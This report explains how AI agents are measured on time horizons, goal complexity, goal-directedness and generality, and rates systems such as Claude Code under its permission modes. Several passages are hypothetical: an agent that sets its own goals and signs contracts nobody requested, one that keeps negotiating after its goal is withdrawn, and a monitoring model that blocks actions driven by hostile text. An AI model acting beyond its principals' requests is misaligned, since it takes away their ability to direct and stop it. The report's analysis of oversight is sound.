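### Timing people on the same tasks

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's most usable suggestion is to compare plan length, the number of steps a goal requires, with what people need to achieve the same goal. As an example, they cite research that measures the length of a task by human working time. Wang and colleagues also counted steps, but to measure autonomy, so nearly the same data can support ratings on two different dimensions.

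*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), from the testing organisation METR, used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out a particular type of file from a list of four, took people a few seconds. A nine-minute task was to find and fix an error in the input files for a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task was to make a program for testing trading strategies 30 times faster without losing any of its functions.

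Skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average made more than 800 timed attempts at the tasks, totalling 2,529 hours. The researchers set each task's length at the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, an average that gives less weight to unusually long times. For 21 tasks without a human time, they used their own estimates. Each AI agent then attempted each task about eight times, and a program marked every attempt as a success or a failure.

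The agents succeeded less often as the tasks got longer. For each agent, the researchers fitted an S-shaped logistic curve to this decline. The task length at which the curve passes through 50% is the agent's time horizon. With task lengths compared in doublings, the curve is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−b × log₂(h / t)</sup>)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon and b is the slope, which determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. For example, if an agent has a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6 per doubling, a four-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the probability of success is 1 / (1 + e<sup>1.2</sup>), or about 23%. METR's formula uses natural logarithms, which would make the same slope about 0.87.

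| Time a person needs | 12 minutes | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's chance of success | 80% | 65% | 50% | 35% | 23% | 14% |

A user who needs the agent to succeed 80% of the time should therefore give it 12-minute tasks rather than one-hour ones. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real agents, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

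The curve averages over tasks of the same length, which can hide large differences between them. METR's page of current measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An owner who knows which third a task belongs to can predict the outcome much better than they could from the curve alone.

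### Horizons in 2026

GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3 reached 110 minutes in 2025. Kwa and colleagues calculated that the time horizon of the leading models doubled about every 207 days over that period (95% confidence interval: 166 to 240 days).

METR (2026) put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours and 59 minutes in March. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), by METR's Ajeya Cotra, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's test suite had about 230 tasks by then, but none longer than 30 hours. The interval is so wide because the model succeeded at most of the long tasks, which left little evidence of where its success rate would fall to 50%.

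The same analysis from METR shows how much the estimate depends on choices that reasonable people could make differently:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Use only the tasks that METR has not published | Falls to 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | Falls to about 9 hours |
| Treat no task as longer than 8 hours | Falls by 10–15%, as for other recent models |
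| Correct for errors in the human times | Falls by perhaps 30%, though 0% to 60% is possible |

A model's 50% horizon can fall when it does better on short tasks. Leading models sometimes fail very easy tasks, and the logistic curve can fit those failures only by sloping more gently, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. Without the failures, the curve is steeper, so the 50% horizon falls while the 80% horizon almost doubles, to over two hours.

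In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In November it published an update with new tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The one-week figure is probably rough because, as Cotra noted of the earlier suite, there are fewer very long tasks, and their lengths are more often estimates than recorded times.

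The rate of growth is better established than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a blog post by ErnestScribbler, repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. An error that affects all models alike shifts the whole trend up or down without changing its slope.

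Even a steady trend in time horizons may not mean that the difficulty of the tasks AI can complete is rising steadily. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical study of METR's data, found that the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty for AI well overall, but that the relationship has a kink between about 2 and 30 minutes. Within that range, doubling the human time may therefore not mean the same increase in difficulty as elsewhere.

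### Objections to time horizons

A success rate of 50% is too low for most practical purposes. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, all of them very short, and that a few faulty tasks could distort the result. It expects the trend at 99% to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%, which are similar. This helps forecasters more than users, who need to know how long a task they can safely hand over today. If the curve in the example above held at its extremes, the agent with a 60-minute horizon would have a 99% horizon of about 18 seconds.

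Critics also question whether human time is a good measure of difficulty for a machine. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) observes that AI struggles with some simple tasks in spatial reasoning and intuitive physics, but quickly does other tasks that would take people an extremely long time. In Kwa and colleagues' software tasks, human time did predict the models' average success rates well. METR accepts that this doesn't carry over to everything, and expects horizons on economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A two-hour horizon in programming therefore doesn't imply a two-hour horizon in event planning. Measuring event planning separately would be expensive because each new set of tasks needs its own study of human times, as *BRIDGE* (2026) points out.

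The time also depends on which humans do the work. When Kwa and colleagues had contractors make real repairs to METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. An agent's success matched the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. METR says a two-hour task is one that takes two hours for a new employee or a freelancer who doesn't know the project. This makes the unit clear, but an employer might easily read "eight hours" as a day's work by an experienced colleague, who could finish the same task in less than two.

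The most serious objection is that the tasks are too tidy. They have clear instructions and results that a program can mark, while much real work has neither. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. The November update therefore included tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models had to design new tests of AI, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

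Two other reports from November support this. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. However, these METR-style horizons were extrapolated from the models' scores on a general index of capabilities, not measured by METR, so the size of the gap is uncertain, though the other evidence also suggests that a gap exists.

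### What human time leaves out of goal complexity

A long task is not necessarily complex. If an agent had to solve a thousand unrelated maths problems that each took a person an hour, METR would count this as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share the work. A long task in METR's sense is one that people can't easily split up, such as repairing a complicated system in which each fix exposes a new fault. The subgoals of such a task must depend on one another, so the time horizon is closer to a measure of goal complexity than a count of steps is.

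But the horizon still combines features that the GC scale is supposed to distinguish. Kwa and colleagues scored many of their tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", including limited resources, novelty and an environment that changes while the agent works. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones, although they improved at a similar pace on messier and less messy tasks. In the conference example, the budget is a limited resource and the extra registrations are a change in the environment. An agent might manage a conference with a generous budget but fail at one with a tighter budget, even if both would take a human organiser the same number of hours.

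Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not say which horizon corresponds to which level, and there is no obvious conversion. A rater could match tasks by how long they take a human, then vary one feature at a time. For example, an agent might plan the same conference with and without a spending limit, and then with and without a late cancellation. The results would show which kind of complexity makes the agent fail. This is more useful to someone deciding what to delegate than a single level or a number of hours.

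### Complex goals and consistent pursuit

An agent can also be highly goal-directed, in the sense that a goal explains its behaviour well, while the goal itself is very simple. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* turns goal-directedness into a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. The calculation starts with a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a score according to how well it meets the goal. It then has three steps:

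1. For every average score that an agent could achieve, find the policy (the rule for choosing actions) that reaches this average while otherwise being as random as possible. The randomness ensures that the policy assumes nothing about the agent except how well it pursues the goal. The resulting set runs from incompetent to perfect agents.
2. Find the policy in the set that best predicts what the real agent does.
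3. Measure how much better this policy predicts the agent's actions than random guessing would.

Suppose a coding agent repeatedly chooses between two repairs, only one of which works. If it always chooses the working repair, a policy that pursues working software predicts every choice, and the MEG is 1 bit per choice. If it chooses correctly 90% of the time, the MEG is 0.53 bits. If it chooses at random, the goal does not help predict its choices, and the MEG is zero.

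MEG is largely independent of the goal's complexity. A controller that always picks the one correct switch out of 1,024 scores 10 bits for a single choice, although turning on a light is only a GC.1 goal. The agent choosing between two repairs can't score more than 1 bit per choice, even if each repair is part of an elaborate project. MEG therefore can't replace a goal complexity rating, and comparing MEG between agents with different numbers of options would be misleading.

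A low MEG also has two possible explanations. An agent that picks repairs at random may be unable to tell which one works, or it may be able to tell but fail to use that ability. Tom Everitt and colleagues examined this difference in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025). They used subtasks to estimate each language model's abilities, then compared that estimate with the model's performance on a larger task that needed the same abilities. Most of the models did not fully use their abilities.

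A tester could make the same comparison for the conference by testing the agent's skills separately. If the agent reliably finds the cheapest of five quotes when that is its only task, but books the first venue it sees when organising the whole event, it has the skill and isn't using it. A tester who looked only at the finished conference would give the agent a low goal complexity rating, which could rise quickly if a developer changed the prompt or the scaffold so that the agent compared quotes every time. For safety purposes, the tester would want to know both what the agent usually achieves and what its separate skills would allow.

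### Vague instructions and self-chosen goals

The highest level of the scale, GC.5, requires an agent both to interpret underspecified objectives and to "generate its own goal structures in an unbounded way". An agent could have one of these abilities without the other. Lassiter and Bent list them separately when they describe goal-directed behaviour as the ability to form, understand and achieve objectives.

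An assistant could be excellent at interpreting vague requests without ever starting a project of its own. If organisers told it to "sort out the conference", it might look at last year's event, work out what they care about and ask about anything it can't infer, but the goal would still come from them. A simple robot could choose its own destinations and travel to each by the most direct route. It would generate its own goals, but each would be only GC.1. This robot doesn't fit the scale, because an agent must satisfy all the lower levels to reach GC.5.

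The two abilities also go wrong in different ways. An agent that misreads a vague instruction does something its principal did not intend. For example, if an organiser asks it to make a conference cheaper, it might cancel the sign-language interpreter. Clearer instructions would help, as would having the agent check before making such a change. Testers can look for this problem by giving agents vague requests and asking the people who wrote the requests whether they got what they wanted.

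Clearer instructions help much less with an agent that generates its own goals, because it may understand its instructions perfectly and pursue something else as well. An agent that decided the conference should become an annual event might start signing contracts for next year. Its principal would need to limit what it can sign, watch what it does and be able to stop it. A tester also can't check the result against a request, because nobody made one.

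An agent that gets better at interpreting vague requests can become safer, because it makes fewer mistakes about what people want, but one that starts to set its own goals can become less safe, because it is harder to direct. A single rating of GC.5 would record both changes as the same increase. It would be clearer to rate goal complexity up to GC.4 and to record separately how vague an instruction the agent can handle and where its goals come from.

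To record where goals come from, a rater has to distinguish an agent's own goals from ordinary subgoals. Every agent at GC.3 or above produces subgoals that nobody listed, such as negotiating a discount with the venue, but these serve the goal that its principal set. One way to tell them apart is to withdraw the original goal. If the organisers cancel the conference, an agent that pursued the discount only for the conference should stop negotiating, except as needed to wind up the bookings. If it keeps negotiating for a better price, the organisers' request no longer explains why it is pursuing the discount.

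## How general is an agent, and how can breadth be counted?

An agent that organises conferences well may be useless for anything else, and its goal complexity rating would not reveal this. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore rate the range of an agent's work separately, as generality:

| Level | What the agent can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| G.0: null value | No task in any domain | A program that crashes whenever it starts |
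| G.1: single speciality | Masters one task but can't transfer the skill to close relatives | A program that plays only chess |
| G.2: task domain mastery | Masters a set of closely related tasks | A program that plays chess, draughts and Go |
| G.3: multiple task domains | Works successfully in domains that need different abilities | An assistant that translates letters, solves logic puzzles and writes songs |
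| G.4: majority of task domains | Works successfully in most domains of human cognitive work | A stand-in for people in most mental work |
| G.5: fully general | Performs every human cognitive task | A stand-in for people in all mental work |

The difference between G.1 and G.2 depends on transfer. Legg and Hutter (2007) observe in *Universal Intelligence* that the chess champion Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules changed, while IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

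From G.3 upwards, a rater has to count domains, which requires a list of domains, a weight for each and a pass mark. Suppose an agent passes in writing, mathematics and reasoning but fails in vision and hearing. Three domains out of five is a majority, so the agent is G.4. If the rater splits vision into counting objects, reading charts and judging distances, the agent passes in three out of seven and drops to G.3.

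The required standard of performance is also unclear. G.1 and G.2 require mastery, whereas G.3 and G.4 require only that the agent operate successfully. An agent that does most things acceptably but masters none could therefore reach G.4 without meeting the standard for G.1.

### Summing over every possible environment

Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a list of domains by including every environment whose behaviour a computer program can describe. An environment here is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when someone tosses two coins, and gets a reward if it is right. An agent's universal intelligence is a weighted sum of its performance in all such environments:

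Υ(π) = sum over all environments μ of 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> × V<sub>μ</sub>(π)

Here π is the agent, and V<sub>μ</sub>(π) is its expected total reward in environment μ, which is at most 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 to come next, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. The weights are meant to reward agents that make the simpler guess. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to define intelligence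 by performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

A toy case with only three environments shows what the sum measures:

| Agent | Simplest environment (weight 0.5) | Middle environment (weight 0.25) | Most complex environment (weight 0.125) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist in the simplest | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Generalist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| Specialist in the most complex | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.125 |

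The specialist in the simplest environment scores higher than the generalist, even though it achieves nothing anywhere else. This happens because the sum mixes breadth with performance. That is not a fault in a definition of intelligence, which is what Legg and Hutter wanted, but it makes the score a poor substitute for a generality rating.

Real specialists usually resemble the last row of the table. Describing chess takes a fairly long program, so Deep Blue's skill at chess adds little to its score, and it scores almost nothing elsewhere. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very basic learning program that records which actions have brought reward after each observation and usually repeats the best one. A very high score still requires breadth. In the toy case, an agent can score above 0.5 only if it has some success in at least two environments.

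As with goals, the length of an environment's description is a poor guide to its difficulty. An elaborate environment is still very easy if it gives the agent full reward whatever it does. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in every case. The ranking of agents can also change with the reference machine, in effect the programming language used to measure description length. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tried to approximate the score but warned that building a practical test is not straightforward.

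Universal intelligence also covers far more than G.4 and G.5. Those levels concern what people can do, whereas most computable environments are unlike anything a person meets. Legg and Hutter wonder whether humans would score much higher than some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for processing information from human senses.

### Breadth at a chosen standard

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, separate the two things that universal intelligence combines. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people. Generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a chosen level of performance. They define five levels of performance above zero:

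| Performance | Standard | Example of a narrow system |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Detectors of toxic comments |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammar checkers |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo |
| Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |

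From the Competent level upwards, a system is compared only with people who have the relevant skill. Its English writing, for instance, is compared with that of literate adults who are fluent in English.

A general system is rated at the highest level it reaches on most tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged leading chatbots to be Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, which made them "Emerging AGI". In *Do we already have AGI?* (2026), Todd agreed that AI had not reached the Competent level across the full range of tasks, partly because models could not manage projects lasting more than a couple of days. Newer models have longer time horizons, at least in software, so that part of the argument is already weaker.

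Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that Morris and colleagues' scheme has only two categories of breadth, narrow and general. Their own scale has more levels of breadth but doesn't grade performance. Lassiter and Bent describe the difference this way: Morris and colleagues' levels depend on minimum performance, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's depend on how many tasks an agent masters and how varied they are. A rater could combine the two and report, for example, that an agent is G.4 at the Competent level but only G.3 at the Expert level, which would also make explicit how well an agent must perform a task for it to count.

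Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks to include and what share of them a general system must pass. They expect the share to be very high but below 100%, because individual people have gaps too. Testers can show that a system falls short by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. Showing that a system is general is harder, because they would need a wide set of tasks and would have to keep adding new ones.

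Another open question is whether a generality rating should require particular tasks. Morris and colleagues stress learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, but the G scale includes neither. An agent that works in three domains and could learn a fourth in a day gets the same rating as one that works in three and will never learn another, although the first could soon be doing work nobody has tested it on.

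### Ten domains and one total

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) supplies both a list of cognitive domains and a weight for each. It defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The list has ten domains, each worth 10% of the total score. It comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of statistical work on human ability tests. Testers divide each domain into narrower abilities, give the system tasks adapted from tests for people, and add up the points.

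| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

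These figures are now mainly of historical interest. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and in November *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) used the 2025 scores. Todd expected GPT-5.4 with a scaffold to do better than 57%, especially on memory, but not to reach 100%.

The scores can still show how a pass mark affects a generality rating. GPT-5 got at least four points in eight of the ten domains, which would make it G.4. It got at least five points in only five domains, which is not a majority, so raising the pass mark by one point makes it G.3. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a stricter rule, under which a system reaches a level only if its worst result in each family of abilities passes a threshold. If each of the ten domains were a family, GPT-5 would fail any threshold above zero because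 it scored zero for storing memories.

The weights are equally debatable. Hendrycks and colleagues give one point in a hundred to planning, which they test with a two-week trip through three cities, and one point to moving a mouse pointer quickly. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system unable to retain new information could count as generally intelligent, however many points it earned elsewhere. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that averaging lets strength in one domain hide a complete lack of ability in another. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable and that the total can mislead, and they recommend reporting the score for each domain as well.

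Including physical skills makes an even larger difference to the score. Hendrycks and colleagues leave them out, but *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives sensory and motor ability half the weight in its generality score. A system that was perfect at every mental task but had no sensory or motor ability could score 100% on the first measure and only 50% on the second. The G scale refers to cognitive tasks, so it is closer to the measure from Hendrycks and colleagues.

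The choice of list isn't settled either. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a follow-up to "Levels of AGI", argues that existing tests do not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. It proposes a new classification of cognitive abilities.

Researchers also disagree about what should count as having an ability. Hendrycks and colleagues want to test the underlying ability. They call ways of working around a weakness, such as using a search engine to make up for unreliable recall, "capability contortions". Morris and colleagues count what a system can do, however it does it. Their approach suits AI agents better, because an agent includes its scaffold. An agent that uses a file of notes to recall a customer's preferences a week later should count as able to remember them. But Hendrycks and colleagues warn that such substitutes may fail when a job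 needs weeks of accumulated experience, so testers should check an agent's memory over the period its work requires.

### One right answer or sixteen

Tests of current models show how much breadth depends on the reliability a rater requires. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with four versions of the same kind of task. Every model answered each question six times, without tools. The researchers used these answers to calculate how often a model would be right on a single try, and how often it would get all 16 answers right if it tried each version in a family four times.

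The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but on average they got all 16 answers right in only 86% of families. The stricter standard also widened the gaps between models. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind when all 16 answers had to be right.

The researchers sort the families into four groups: mathematics and algorithms, reasoning and language, spatial tasks, and vision. Suppose a rater treats each group as a domain and requires 16 right answers out of 16 in a certain share of its families. The number of domains that a model passes then depends heavily on that share:

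| Model | Domains passed at 70% | Domains passed at 80% | Domains passed at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Some of these results are close to the 90% mark. GPT-6.2 Astra misses it in reasoning and language with a score of 88.9%, but that group has only 18 families and the 95% confidence interval runs from 72% to 100%.

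A language model that classified the errors attributed 73% of wrong answers to visual perception, and a second model attributed 72%. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate test with 2,876 questions, also found consistent weaknesses on visual tasks that people find easy. A rater's choice of weights affects the result here too. Vision makes up 38% of the families in Kelly and colleagues' test, but visual processing makes up only 10% of Hendrycks and colleagues' score, so poor visual perception lowers a model's score much less on the second.

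Measured breadth also depends on how much a model reasons before answering. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, the share of mathematics and algorithm families in which it got all 16 answers right rose from 55% to 98%. In vision the share rose only from 67% to 70%. A generality rating should therefore include the reasoning effort used in testing.

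A model that fails the stricter standard may still have the ability. Most of the 18 models could solve every family at least once in 16 tries. When one of the top 12 made any mistakes in a family, they were usually on only one of the four versions. If breadth counts every kind of task an agent can ever do, these models cover nearly every domain in the test. There is more reason to require consistent answers when an agent will work unattended.

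The test probably understates how reliable models are on ordinary easy questions, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. People were right 90.8% of the time on the final set, less often than any of the five best models. Each person answered a question only once, so this figure doesn't show how consistent people are. Someone with a 90.8% chance of being right on every question would get 16 answers in a row right only about 21% of the time if the errors were independent. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, since someone who understands one version of a task will probably understand the others. Still, before using a pass mark to decide whether an agent matches human breadth, testers should check how many people would meet it.

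### One intricate task or many simple ones

An agent can rate high on goal complexity and low on generality, or the other way round. Suppose a railway company uses an agent only to rebuild its timetable after a breakdown. The agent has to find replacement crews, keep platforms free and protect connections, and each decision limits the others. It can handle a highly complex goal (GC.4), but it has a single speciality (G.1). A phone assistant might translate a sentence, add up a bill, name a bird from a photograph and suggest a rhyme. It works in several domains (G.3), but if it can carry out only one simple request at a time, its goal complexity is minimal (GC.1).

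Developers could raise a system's rating for generality or goal complexity without changing the other. The phone assistant would become more general if it learned to identify songs, but it still couldn't plan a journey with three connections. The railway agent would handle a more complex goal if it also had to keep overtime within a budget, but it would still do only one job.

The two ratings are harder to separate when a complex goal has subgoals in different domains. An agent that fails to organise a conference may lack one of the skills it needs, such as negotiating, or may be unable to coordinate them.

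At the top of the scale, generality includes goal complexity. An agent that can perform every human cognitive task (G.5) can by definition organise a conference, so its goal complexity must be at least GC.4. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also describe more general agents as able to set their own objectives across domains, which adds to the overlap because generating goals is part of GC.5.

Testers can measure generality separately from goal complexity by giving an agent equally simple tasks in many domains, as Kelly and colleagues do. To measure goal complexity, testers can stay within a domain where the agent already has the necessary skills.

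## What happens when real systems are rated?

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rated four systems on their scales: AlphaGo; ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot from 2022; Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, with tools that let it do things such as control a web browser; and a driverless taxi from Waymo.

| System rated | Autonomy (A) | Efficacy (E) | Goal complexity (GC) | Generality (G) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
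| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The levels given to each system are judgements, supported by a paragraph of reasons. The profiles illustrate the method with systems from 2016 to 2025, so they are a poor guide to what agents can do now.

### Four systems in no single order

Under Dung's rule, one agent can rank above another only if it scores no lower on any dimension. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks above both AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5, and the Waymo car ranks above AlphaGo. The other three pairs can't be ranked. ChatGPT-3.5 is more general than AlphaGo but less autonomous. It is also more general than the car, which rates higher on every other dimension. The car has more autonomy and efficacy than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but is less general.

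If the levels are added up, the order of the four systems depends on how the dimensions are weighted. With equal weights, the totals are 7 for AlphaGo, 10 for ChatGPT-3.5, 13 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 14 for the car. If generality counts w times as much as each of the other dimensions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 10 + 3w and the car scores 12 + 2w, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks higher than the car when w is more than 2.

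The total has no clear meaning even with agreed weights, because the levels give only an order, like finishing positions in a race. Someone who thought the step from one domain to several was unusually large could number the six generality levels 0, 1, 2, 5, 6 and 7. The levels would stay in the same order, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's total would become 15, higher than the car's.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel draw each profile as a four-cornered shape on a chart. They don't add the levels together, but the chart may tempt readers to compare the shapes' areas, which depend on how the axes are arranged. With the same ratings, AlphaGo's shape has an area of 5 square units if autonomy is opposite goal complexity and 6 if it is opposite efficacy.

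A total would also hide how much human supervision a system needs, which a safety tester has to know. An imaginary agent rated A.2, E.4, GC.4 and G.4 would total 14, the same as the self-driving Waymo car, but would need a person ready to take control at any time.

### Checking the ratings against the definitions

AlphaGo's efficacy rating is hard to derive from the matrix. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate it E.1, the level for constrained impact, because it has to follow the rules of Go and can affect only the outcome of a game. But they also credit it with "complete mastery within this limited domain", which sounds like comprehensive impact, and comprehensive impact in a simulated environment is E.3.

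"Impact" could mean either how many kinds of things an agent can change or how fully it controls the result. E.1 makes more sense for judging risk, since nothing AlphaGo does on the board can hurt anyone. But a second rater who started from "complete mastery" could reasonably choose E.3, the same level as an agent that can operate a computer.

AlphaGo's autonomy rating raises a similar problem. AlphaGo gets A.3 because people have to start and end its games, fix technical faults and make sure it follows tournament procedure. During a game, however, it chooses every move itself, which fits the description of A.4 (all tasks in certain circumstances). The Waymo car gets A.4 even though a passenger has to request the ride and remote staff may help in unusual situations. If AlphaGo also got A.4, it would rate higher on autonomy than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and only two of the six pairs would still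 have a clear order.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel may have rated ChatGPT-3.5's goal complexity one level too high. They give it GC.3, which requires an agent to break a complex goal into subgoals, because it responds sensibly to complicated requests. But they add that it lacks the reasoning to break requests into subtasks when the goals are complex enough, so a stricter rater could choose GC.2.

### Rating Claude Code in late 2026

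Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a useful test case because many people rely on it and its permissions are well documented. Anthropic reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week using it.

In early 2026 Claude Code started by default in manual mode, in which it asks the user before most edits and commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced an opt-in alternative in which a second model reviews the agent's actions. Auto mode became the starting mode for new sessions on several paid plans on August 14, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, lists it as the built-in default on every plan for people working in a terminal or the VS Code editor. The reviewing model blocks actions that go beyond the user's request, target unfamiliar infrastructure or seem to result from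 hostile text that the agent has read.

The following ratings are for a developer who uses auto mode on a project that colleagues share online:

| Dimension | Rating | Range | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A.4 | A.3 to A.4 | The agent edits files and runs commands without asking. It goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. A.3 is possible because a few critical actions still need the user. |
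| Efficacy | E.3 | E.3 to E.4 | It makes lasting changes to files and shared code. This is E.3 if the rater treats software as a mediated environment and E.4 if the rater treats it as physical. |
| Goal complexity | GC.4 | GC.3 to GC.4 | It can draw up a plan and work on a large task for hours. The documentation does not show how well it balances subgoals that conflict. |
| Generality | G.3 | G.2 to G.4 | It can do many kinds of office work by writing and running code. G.2 is possible if only software work counts, and G.4 if everything the model knows counts. |

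The ranges allow 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 different profiles for one product in one setting, and some of these differences affect comparisons. If Claude Code is rated E.3, neither it nor the Waymo car clearly ranks higher, because the car has more efficacy and Claude Code is more general. If Claude Code is rated E.4, it rates at least as high as the car on all four properties, only because the rater has put software in a different column of the matrix.

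The main ratings differ from those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet only in autonomy, which rises from A.3 to A.4. Yet recent models can complete software tasks that take a person about a working week, far longer than the tasks models could manage in 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was already rated GC.4 for goal complexity, and GC.5 requires an agent to generate its own goals. The scale therefore has no separate level for an agent that handles much longer projects but still takes its goals from a user.

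A separate assessment supports a rating below GC.5. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (Presgraves, 2026) used documentation from May 2026 to rate Claude Code on seven dimensions, each on a scale from 0 to 5, with separate scores for when it is working for a user and when it is idle. Claude Code scored 3 for goal formation while working and 0 while idle. Anything it did while idle came from schedules that users had set.

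### Permissions that change the profile

Users of Claude Code can change its autonomy or efficacy without changing the model:

| Setting | Autonomy | Efficacy | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual mode | A.2 | E.3 | The agent asks before most edits, commands and uses of the network. |
| Plan mode | A.2 | E.2 | It explores and proposes changes, but normally edits no source code until the user approves the plan. |
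| Accept-edits mode | A.2 to A.3 | E.3 | It edits files in the project folder freely and still asks before many other commands. |
| Bypass mode | A.4 to A.5 | E.3 | It asks about almost nothing, and no second model reviews its actions. |
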